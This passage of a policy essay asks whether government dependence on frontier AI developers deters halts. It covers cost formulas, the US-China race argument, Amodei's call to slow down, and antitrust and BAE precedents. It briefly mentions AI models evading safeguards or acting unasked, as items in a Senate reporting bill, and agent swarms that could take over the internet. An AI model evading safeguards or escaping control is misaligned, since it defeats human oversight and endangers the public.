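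*Let the Worst One Fail*, another paper on bank rescues, offers a partial solution. It shows that a government that cannot refuse every rescue can still discipline banks by supporting the best performers and closing the worst. The scheme still works well when banks are only partly interchangeable. By analogy, a government that would never accept a loss of 120 to halt four developers might readily accept a loss of 10 to halt the one with the worst safety record. But officials would need a ranking they trusted, and the approach would not help if all four companies were dangerous in the same way.

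### Lindblom and the fear of a slowdown

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom's explanation for E requires no lobbying or corruption. In 1977 he wrote of "the privileged position of business", a phrase that Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies to Tesla's dealings with a German state government. Lindblom developed the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). As Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) summarises it, a government in a market economy has to induce people to invest or hire because it cannot order them to. When a reform makes investment less attractive, companies cut back without anyone organising them. Unemployment rises or growth slows, and politicians who foresee this leave the reform alone. Political scientists call this structural power because it comes from business's place in the economy.

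Those who think AI has this kind of power can point to American growth figures. Bove reports that investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth in the first quarter of 2026. Sacks's claim that AI accounted for 75% of growth comes from this figure, but it overstates AI's share because these categories include much spending unrelated to AI. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points that quarter, so the two contributions add up to more than total growth, which other items reduced. Even so, a president who believed the 75% figure would expect stopping the industry to do great harm to the economy.

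The theory fits an industry-wide halt much better than a halt of one company. If the government stops Anthropic, investors can put their money into OpenAI, and the economy need not suffer much. Governments also do regulate profitable industries, and Lindblom, as Farrelly notes, thought that the market only discourages reform and does not prevent it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have themselves promoted the idea that they are essential to national security. In talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg described American technology companies as a key asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Anthropic told the government that authoritarian regimes were already courting American AI companies. If officials accept these arguments, acting against the companies will seem more damaging before any official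 has measured the damage.

### Supplier hold-up

Once one side of a deal has made investments that are worth little outside it, the other side can demand better terms, because the investor would lose most of what it invested by leaving. Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson and others developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why some companies buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them.

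The Maven Smart System shows how a military can become dependent on an AI supplier. Google was the main industry partner on the original Project Maven, which began in 2017, but withdrew a year later when thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon replaced Google with Palantir quickly and without much trouble, but then came to depend on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded the system's development, while Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They argue that the armed forces have limited ability to control or oversee their AI because they mostly rent it.

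An AI supplier can also change what its product will do. In *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?*, technology executive Shazhaev (2026) warns that a military workflow can break overnight if a developer tightens its rules even slightly. This is less of a danger with a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter once the government had it, but the developer still decides what goes into the next version.

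A developer facing a halt could use this dependence against the government by warning that the order would delay an update the armed forces were waiting for, or take engineers away from a classified project. S would then be larger than a list of current services suggests. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has ever made such a threat to escape regulation. Anthropic probably had the best opportunity in early 2026, when the Pentagon relied on Claude for its classified work, but it offered to help with the handover.

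Hold-up can also work in the state's favour. A developer that has spent months obtaining security clearances and building a special version of its model for one customer has made investments it cannot easily take elsewhere. Premium Times' *AI, National Security, and the Return of Sovereignty Politics* adds that AI companies need governments for regulatory stability and geopolitical backing as well as revenue. The Pentagon used Claude for most of a year under terms it later rejected, but when the two sides fought over those terms, the department found other suppliers and Anthropic lost the business. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls it "always untenable" for a private company to set binding ethical terms for the US government, though "always" is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier use of Claude.

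### Who estimates the danger

Different officials supply the different terms in the formula, and reliance changes which officials take part in the decision. The formula simplifies this by treating the government as one person with one set of numbers.

Once the military uses a product, defence officials have a reason to oppose its removal. When the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, officials at the National Security Agency argued that losing the Mythos model would make it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in military systems. The agency got permission to keep using versions of the model experimentally, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting. It was testing Mythos on American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A senior official who had recently left the government compared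 giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament". The agency's officials were resisting the loss of their own access, and they would presumably resist a public halt at least as hard if it also took Mythos away from them.

No agency has an equally direct interest in avoiding the harm, which might fall on hospitals, banks or people in other countries. If officials count all the damage a halt would do but only half the harm it might prevent (H), the lowest probability of harm (p) at which they would halt a sole supplier doubles from 5% to 10%. But security agencies also see threats that other departments miss. An agency that has watched a model break into protected networks may be the first to want it off the market.

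Officials also depend on developers for much of their estimate of p. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. An India Narrative report carried by the Indian news agency IANS in November 2026 said Washington will have to depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently.

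Bad information does the most damage where reliance is already high. Suppose the true p is 8% but a developer's own tests suggest 3%. If the developer is one of four interchangeable suppliers, the threshold for a halt is 1%, so the government should halt it on either figure. If it is the sole supplier, the threshold is 5%, and officials who rely on the developer's figure will wrongly decide against a halt. Officials can discount what an interested party tells them, though, and developers sometimes have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, since capability attracts customers.

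People who move between industry and government might bring the industry's assumptions with them, but the evidence for this in frontier AI is thin. Sacks took a venture capitalist's view of regulation into the White House, but Trump may already have agreed with that view and chosen him for it. Shazhaev also reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of backing "woke AI", so his background did not lead him to favor every developer. Lindblom's theory does not depend on such moves. A review of his *Politics and Markets* in the New York Review of Books stressed that business gets its way even where different people run the government and the economy.

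### The customer's leverage

Buying from a developer also gives a government ways to influence it that an ordinary regulator lacks. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power this way. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who can access their models' weights and whether a model had evaded its safeguards or taken actions nobody had asked for. They would have to report incidents such as weight theft within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

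If Congress passed the bill, reliance would improve the government's estimate of p. The Pentagon would learn about dangerous behaviour from a company that wanted to keep its contract, and officials could compare the company's reports with their own tests. But the bill is meant to protect the Pentagon's own systems and operations. The Pentagon has its own reasons to keep the product, and the information might not reach an official at the Commerce Department who could order a halt.

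A customer can also demand repairs. If the Pentagon makes a sole supplier fix a flaw, and this lowers the model's p from 6% to 2%, p falls below the 5% threshold. A halt is no longer justified, and the public is safer. Anyone counting halts would see only that the government had left an important supplier alone. This makes it harder to show that reliance protects developers, because the absence of a halt could mean either that the government had the problem fixed or that it was afraid to act.

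But officials may want something other than safety. In 2026 the Pentagon used its leverage to get rid of Anthropic's restrictions, and Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon's deals with rival companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Shazhaev thinks this kind of pressure begins only when a government relies on a tool and cannot easily replace it. If he is right, the dependence that gives a government a motive to influence a developer can also lead it to demand fewer safeguards.

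A military also has a selfish reason to stop using an unreliable product. A targeting system that produces false information, or refuses to answer during an operation, can get soldiers killed, so losing it would do less harm than its users might think. If S for a sole supplier fell from 30 to 10 for this reason, the lowest p for a halt would fall from 5% to 3%. *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* makes a related case for open-weight models, which the government can inspect and test itself. But a dissatisfied customer can solve its own problem by cancelling the contract, which leaves the model on sale to everyone else.

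### Why a training halt turns on the lead over rivals

In a training halt, models already in use keep running, so S is close to zero. For all four suppliers, removing the 60 for lost services cuts the total cost from 120 to 60 and the lowest p from 12% to 6%. An official worried about losing a tool that works today has little reason to object to a training halt.

S would not stay at zero through a long halt, because a military that went years without a new version would be using an ageing product with known weaknesses. A halt of a few months would probably do little of this harm.

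Because a training halt leaves current services running, the defence case against it rests almost entirely on R. E may still be large, because investors are paying for data centres on the expectation of better models, but that concerns the Treasury more than the Pentagon. R could also be higher than in a deployment halt, which lets developers keep improving the models they can't sell. If E stays at 30, the government should order an industry-wide training halt once p passes 3.5% if R is 5, or 13% if R is 100. A defence official who wants to prevent a training halt therefore has to argue that the lead over China is large, valuable and easy to lose.

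## The argument that a halt would hand the lead to China

Trump's version of the case against slowing AI development is "whoever wins AI wins". Spelled out as an argument against a halt, it needs four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. A halt would forfeit the American lead.
3. China would not halt as well.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the halt would avert.

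The first three determine the size of R, the loss of lead in the formula, and the fourth compares that loss with the danger. Race framing presents AI as a race against a rival state, where delay means losing. People who use this framing usually take all four for granted.

### Who makes the argument

The Trump administration wrote the idea of an AI race into policy in July 2025. In his opening statement to the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s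 ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down. In Ireland the next day, Trump said that some regulation might be needed, but did not specify what kind, and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he then called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Later that month, he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). He repeated this position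 in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Trump was making two different arguments. If the danger is a hoax, p × H is close to zero and no halt would be justified, regardless of China. The race argument matters only to people who think the danger may be real but still oppose a halt. Its most serious version therefore comes from the developers, who have warned about their own products for years.

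Several of them made the argument in March 2025, when the government asked for advice on the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes their submissions. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition and asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

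Anthropic later set out the reasoning in a paper on AI leadership in 2028. The company argued that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it, so democracies have to lead. It said they already have far more computing power than China and mainly need to avoid squandering that advantage. Combined with Amodei's testimony, this makes an argument that someone who fears AI can accept. If the careful side stops, a less careful one will build the same technology, and the danger will arise anyway but be managed less well.

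The argument also suits companies that want government contracts and few rules, though that doesn't make its premises false. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen appealed to fear of Chinese domination in an essay against AI safety regulation.

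An official who worries mainly about China could still support some halts, such as the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models off the market, because it was an export control aimed at foreign nationals. The same official would find it much harder to support an order that slowed American developers.

### How large the lead is, and whether it lasts

Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models. One of its measures comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Abiri reports these figures from the 2025 edition:

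| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The 2026 edition of the index puts the gap at 2.7%. Percentages like these can make the two countries look closer than they are. No model can score above 100 on MMLU, so once two models are near the top, the test cannot show that one is much better at harder work.

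Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, because it shows how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current level. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at about six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. Following lets them reuse efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, train on the same specialised data at lower cost, and train on the outputs of better models, a method called distillation. Moonshot, one of the companies accused of distilling models without permission, has denied that its Kimi K3 model improved that way.

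Abiri thinks the first premise fails because leads in AI don't last. China caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes this partly to falling costs. The price of running a model of a given standard fell 280-fold in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched an American model after spending $6 million on training, compared with about $100 million for its American competitors, although DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Knowledge also spreads when companies release their models' weights and when researchers change jobs.

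Those who expect the lead to last point to the cost of data centres, China's shortage of advanced chips and the difficulty customers have in switching products. By late 2026 the evidence on chips had moved somewhat in their favour. Chinese companies had been getting 24% of their AI computing power by renting chips abroad, according to a think-tank estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The export rule of November 19 restricts these rentals. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, may slip into 2027. Moonshot's major releases could move from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Analysts expect the gap to widen in the near term, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei to replace part of the lost computing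 power by 2027. Much depends on enforcement and on how many chips smugglers can bring into China.

So the United States can probably keep a lead of some months, and perhaps stretch it to a year. That is a real military advantage if, for example, the National Security Agency uses the time to find and repair weaknesses in American networks before China has a comparable model, but it is far from "decisive and lasting". To become so, the lead would probably have to grow by itself, for instance because the leader's models did so much of the research on their successors that rivals fell further behind every month. If that began to happen, China's record of catching up would be a poor guide to the future. A change from 1.7% to 2.7% on an index, even if the two figures are comparable, is too small to be evidence that this is happening.

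### How quickly a halt would use up the lead

Suppose the American lead is 6.5 months and every American developer stops training. The table shows the lead that would remain if China kept its usual pace, and if it slowed to half that pace without new American models to follow. The half-pace figure is an illustrative assumption.

| Length of the training halt | China at its usual pace | China at half pace |
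|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US 3.5 months ahead | US 5 months ahead |
| 6 months | US 0.5 months ahead | US 3.5 months ahead |
| 12 months | China 5.5 months ahead | US 0.5 months ahead |

The second premise is therefore false for a short halt and plausible for one lasting a year. The right-hand column may be too generous in the early months, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they had nearly caught up. Only then would they have to advance on their own.

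Measures milder than a full halt would give up less of the lead over China. ChinaTalk considers two. In the first, the government limits developers' computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. The lead would shrink but probably not disappear, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power loses only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2).

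In a deployment halt, companies keep building models but hold each one back longer for testing. If an American developer waits an extra six months, its Chinese rivals go six months without a new model to copy, so the lead hardly changes and might even grow. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. The race argument is therefore weakest against this kind of halt, provided the developer keeps the unreleased weights secure.

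The first two premises are also in tension. If China can catch up within months, a halt forfeits the lead quickly, but a lead that easy to close was never worth much. A lead that is hard to close is worth more, but it should also survive a short halt. People who call the lead both enormously valuable and too fragile for a three-month pause need to explain why those particular months matter. One possible reason is that AI is about to start speeding up its own development, but a cautious regulator would probably want to stop at the same moment.

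A government could also pair a halt with tighter chip controls to slow China down. But the Chinese government would then have less reason to cooperate with a country that was using the halt to hold China back.

### Whether China would stop too

The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI risk, but their public statements do not mention stopping any AI developers. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade-consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next round is planned for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the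 technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for a central role for the United Nations, as Yeni Şafak reports in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

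Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America that before the incident channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. In the same article, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire suggests that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

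Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

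The third premise is therefore right about the present, since China has made no public offer to halt. It is weaker as a prediction of how China would respond to a US offer to halt. Chinese leaders speak warmly of global governance, and Xi said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But Abiri finds that China resists any framework that might limit its own progress, much as the United States rejects global caps on the grounds that authoritarian states would ignore them. By his count, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed, contains one binding commitment, which is to meet again. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the competition itself for blocking an international framework. If that is correct, the race argument helps make its third premise true by encouraging the competition.

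If each government would most like to continue while the other stops, each will continue whatever the other does, even though both might be better off stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement solves it. If each would most like both to stop, and continues only because it expects the other to, a believable promise and some way to check it could be enough. Governments that take the danger seriously are more likely to prefer that both stop. An American president who calls the danger a hoax gives Beijing little reason to think he would keep to a joint halt.

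Checking compliance with a halt might be feasible for the largest training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide, as Belfield argued. It would be harder if Chinese developers rented computing power in third countries.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Abiri accepts that national security comes first but argues that racing damages it. In the near term, AI without safeguards makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, it could help small groups build biological weapons that only a few state laboratories can make today. In the long term, developers racing each other could release systems that nobody can control. In each period, he argues, rivals have the dangerous capability within months, so a faster American developer also spreads it, and the country takes on a lasting risk for a temporary lead.

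Abiri's argument supports keeping rules more than it supports ordering a halt. Abiri argues in part that well-designed regulation slows developers only a little, so removing it gains them little. That may be true of testing and disclosure rules, but a halt delays developers by definition.

The speed at which AI spreads is also a problem for him. If China can build the same model seven months later, an American halt postpones much of the harm instead of preventing it. If three quarters of the harm would happen anyway, then in the invented figures used earlier for halting all four developers, H falls from 1,000 to 250, and the lowest probability of harm that justifies the halt rises from 12% to 48%. But China relies on American models, and if it therefore slows down when the United States does, the halt averts more than a quarter of the harm. A delay is also worth having if hospitals and banks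 use it to repair their systems.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the race story more directly. Abiri cites it among several works that dispute the idea of a zero-sum AI arms race, and uses it to argue that the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public is quick to see competition. If one country's gain in AI need not be the other's loss, R is smaller than officials think.

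One reply is that China's leaders also use the language of competition. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. These statements are good evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, because a government can want its own chips and a modern army without believing that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything.

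Another reply, based on values, is that even a short Chinese lead could be dangerous if Beijing used it for repression or to dictate terms to other countries. Amodei gives this reason when he describes China as autocratic and a "high-tech surveillance state". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises that passage and lists the other things Amodei fears from AI, including swarms of armed drones and AI-generated propaganda that manipulates people's behaviour. Any government could do these things, including one that had won the race. The argument is therefore only as strong as the limits on how the winner uses AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon dropped a supplier that insisted on such limits.

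The American public does not seem to share Trump's view of regulation. About eight in ten Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support more regulation of AI, according to polling cited in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. That support might shrink if people heard the argument that regulation would help China. Testing this would require an experiment that presented the argument to a randomly chosen group of respondents and compared their answers with everyone else's. Support for "more regulation" also may not extend to a halt, because the phrase covers much less drastic measures.

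### How Amodei changed his argument

For several years Amodei wanted to slow China down without slowing the United States. In early 2025, after DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls had become "even more existentially important". That December, Chhabra (2025) told senators on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chip controls require nothing of American AI developers, so they are consistent with the race argument.

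Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to Garekar. In the formula's terms, he had raised his estimate of p × H enough to outweigh some loss of lead, which he could do while still believing that the lead mattered.

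His answer on China is that democratic governments should coordinate their safety standards, so that no developer gains by moving to a democracy with laxer ones, and should also negotiate with "authoritarian powers", including China. In 2023 he had treated China's refusal to stop as a reason not to pause, but by 2026 he thought negotiation might change it. Chip controls would help, because a longer lead gives democracies more time to slow down before China catches up.

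Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. He added that any developer frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without permission. The accusation is hard to dismiss, since all of these companies are established and might gain from barriers to entry. Sacks is also right that a developer can slow down on its own, but that doesn't answer Amodei, who had said that one company acting alone would not be enough. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to American competitors long before Chinese competition becomes a factor.

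Others in the industry have also changed their tone. In November 2026 Wang, who had bought the "AI War" advertisement and was by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of humanity losing control of AI. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA.

Neither Wang's essay nor Amodei's persuaded the administration, and Amodei's plan depends on governments acting quickly. He put the danger six to 12 months away. Two months into that period, the American and Chinese leaders had reached an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but the incident channel still needed rules on what each side would report.

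## Earlier cases in which defence needs met law enforcement

Prosecutors and regulators in other industries have also dealt with companies that the military needed, and many records of what each side asked for are now public. These cases help to test whether reliance protects a supplier. But a few famous cases, chosen because they are well documented, cannot show how often defence needs prevail over law enforcement. They also leave out the suits that prosecutors never brought because they expected the military to object. For US antitrust law, which forbids companies to fix prices or monopolise markets, a better basis for a count would be O'Keefe's survey, which is meant to cover every case involving national security.

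### The wartime deferral of antitrust suits

Shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, 56 corporations held almost three quarters of its defence contracts by value, according to Hamilton's *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was investigating many large companies at the time. He argued that enforcement helped the war effort, because companies that conspire to keep prices up do so by producing less. His lawyers reported secret restrictions on the output of aluminium, magnesium, synthetic rubber and military optical instruments, some of them set by agreement with German companies.

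Waller (2004), in *The Antitrust Legacy*, recounts that optical manufacturers threatened the War Department with delays unless the government dropped its suit against them. The threat failed, and no AI developer is known to have made a similar one.

At first the Justice Department and the defence agencies compromised. From April 1941, competitors could cooperate on war production if a government agency asked them to in writing. The department promised not to prosecute them for it, but kept the right to go to court to stop any arrangement that harmed the public.

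The agreement of March 20, 1942 went much further. The attorney general, the secretaries of war and the navy, and Arnold proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that the attorney general and the relevant secretary examine every antitrust investigation and suit. Each would go ahead if the two agreed that it would not seriously interfere with the war. If they disagreed, the secretary could stop it by stating his opinion in a letter, and the attorney general could then only appeal to the president.

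The agreement also had safeguards, which Hamilton, a Justice Department lawyer, quotes. The attorney general would resume a deferred case once it no longer interfered with defence needs, and deferral did not count as an acquittal. The officials would ask Congress to extend the time limit for bringing charges, and would publish every decision. They would never defer a case of actual fraud against the government.

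Roosevelt (1942), in *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War*, wrote that "the war effort must come first and everything else must wait". But he allowed a deferral only where the secretary was satisfied, after studying the particular case with the attorney general, that the war effort would otherwise be in jeopardy. The test was strict, but the secretary who applied it was also the customer, so the official who would suffer the loss of supplies (S in the earlier formula) decided how large that loss was.

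Five days after the agreement, the government settled with Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had divided world markets with the German chemical company IG Farben and left the United States short of artificial rubber. Arnold had been ready to seek criminal indictments. Waller writes that the company used its influence with the War Department, and that Arnold had to accept a settlement that released some key patents and imposed a $50,000 fine. Defence and planning authorities then vetoed "case after case", including some about conduct before the war. When Arnold tried to prosecute the railways for price fixing, the administration quashed the indictment in the name of national defence, and he soon left to become a judge. Waller's account relies heavily on the letters and books of Arnold himself, who was hardly neutral.

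The department resumed many of the deferred cases and prosecuted international cartels vigorously after the war. In its suit against the aluminium producer Alcoa, an appeals court ruled for the government in March 1945 but left the remedy until peacetime. The delay was therefore mostly temporary, as promised, though nobody could reopen the bargain with Standard Oil.

The same conflict arose in a milder form during the Korean War. The United States then had three producers of primary aluminium, and the Antitrust Division wanted the government to give new capacity to newcomers. In August 1951 the attorney general recommended that newcomers receive 174,000 tons of capacity, even if they had to charge more. *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) reports that the mobilisation agencies had not adopted the division's recommendations, and that the division could only advise. Yet new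 producers would have made the military less dependent on any one company, so a later prosecution would have been less disruptive to military supply.

### AT&T in 1956 and 1982

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and owned Western Electric, which made its equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make AT&T give up Western Electric and to break up Western Electric itself. The suit ended in 1956 with what the history site Bunk calls a "far less drastic remedy". AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of most unregulated businesses.

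Defence officials had pressed for the antitrust case against AT&T to be dismissed. The company was building missiles, managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory and about to receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T persuaded the Defense Department that breaking up Western Electric would damage this work, and the department's staff then lobbied Stanley Barnes, the head of the Antitrust Division. In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson also wrote to the attorney general about the danger to defence projects. He drew on a memorandum from AT&T's side, so his warning was at least partly the company's own estimate of the harm. The Justice Department still wanted some concession, to avoid looking soft on monopolies.

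The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 the Defense Department again asked it to drop the case, this time because the armed forces depended on a single, centrally managed telephone network in an emergency. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made the request, and others in the Reagan administration also wanted to end the suit. But the attorney general and his deputy had recused themselves because of conflicts of interest, so the decision fell to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division. Baxter believed in the case and refused, and President Reagan did not overrule him.

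On January 8, 1982, the two sides filed an agreement to dismiss the 1974 suit. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph* lists the agreement among the court papers. In return for the dismissal, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, with assets of about $115 billion, or three quarters of the Bell System's total. American Heritage notes that AT&T also benefited, because it was freed from the restrictions of 1956.

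Baxter's independence explains some of the difference between the two outcomes. Another reason may be that career lawyers at the department had resented the 1956 settlement for years. The remedies also differed, because the 1949 suit had targeted the factories that made defence equipment, whereas in 1982 AT&T kept Western Electric, its long-distance network and its research laboratories, so most of its defence work stayed together. The 1982 settlement still split the telephone network over the Pentagon's objections, but in response to them it required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

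### BAE and the Saudi threat

In July 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with Al-Yamamah, a series of military aircraft contracts with Saudi Arabia. In November 2005, after the SFO demanded details of payments to agents, BAE's lawyers asked the attorney general to stop the inquiry. They said the inquiry would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade.

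The SFO's case controller pointed to Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which forbids prosecutors from considering national economic interests or relations with other states. Ministers raised both of these concerns, as well as counter-terrorism. In January 2006 the attorney general and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided to continue the investigation anyway.

That summer the SFO was about to obtain records of Swiss bank accounts. According to the account the High Court worked from in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), a Saudi representative then told the prime minister's chief of staff that Saudi Arabia would cancel a planned purchase of Typhoon fighters and end intelligence cooperation unless the inquiry stopped. The government did not dispute this account in court, but Prince Bandar bin Sultan, who allegedly made the threat, had no opportunity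 to give his version.

In October the attorney general's office still refused to stop the inquiry. Wardle's deputy said that the arguments were the same as a year earlier and that the feared consequences had not happened. Wardle then met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times, and the ambassador told him that British lives were at risk. On December 8 Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the attorney general that he was acting on national security grounds, although he also mentioned the Typhoon negotiations. Wardle ended the inquiry on December 14. The SFO said it had given no weight to commercial interests.

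Two campaign groups challenged the decision. In April 2008 the High Court ruled against Wardle, holding that an official may give in to such a threat only after showing that no alternative exists. The House of Lords reversed this in July. According to New Law Journal's *Constitutional law* (2008), Lord Bingham reasoned that the question was whether Wardle had stayed within the discretion Parliament gave him, and found that he had. Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale agreed with the result but found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to give way to threats, according to The Corner House and CAAT's *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008).

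Britain feared losing Saudi intelligence far more than it feared losing BAE, so this case is only indirectly about reliance on a company. It is more relevant to the independence of prosecutors and regulators. Wardle withstood a year of pressure while the arguments against the inquiry were mainly commercial and diplomatic, but he gave in when he was told that lives were at risk, because he had no way to check the claim. The High Court accepted that he was in no position to judge the gravity of the risk. An independent AI regulator would be just as vulnerable to an intelligence agency's warning that a halt would lead to deaths, unless it had its own access to the evidence.

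The attorney general had doubts about whether the bribery case could succeed, which may have made it easier to drop. BAE still faced prosecution in the United States, where in 2010 it pleaded guilty to a charge involving false statements about its compliance and paid a $400 million fine.

### Buying from a company the government has banned

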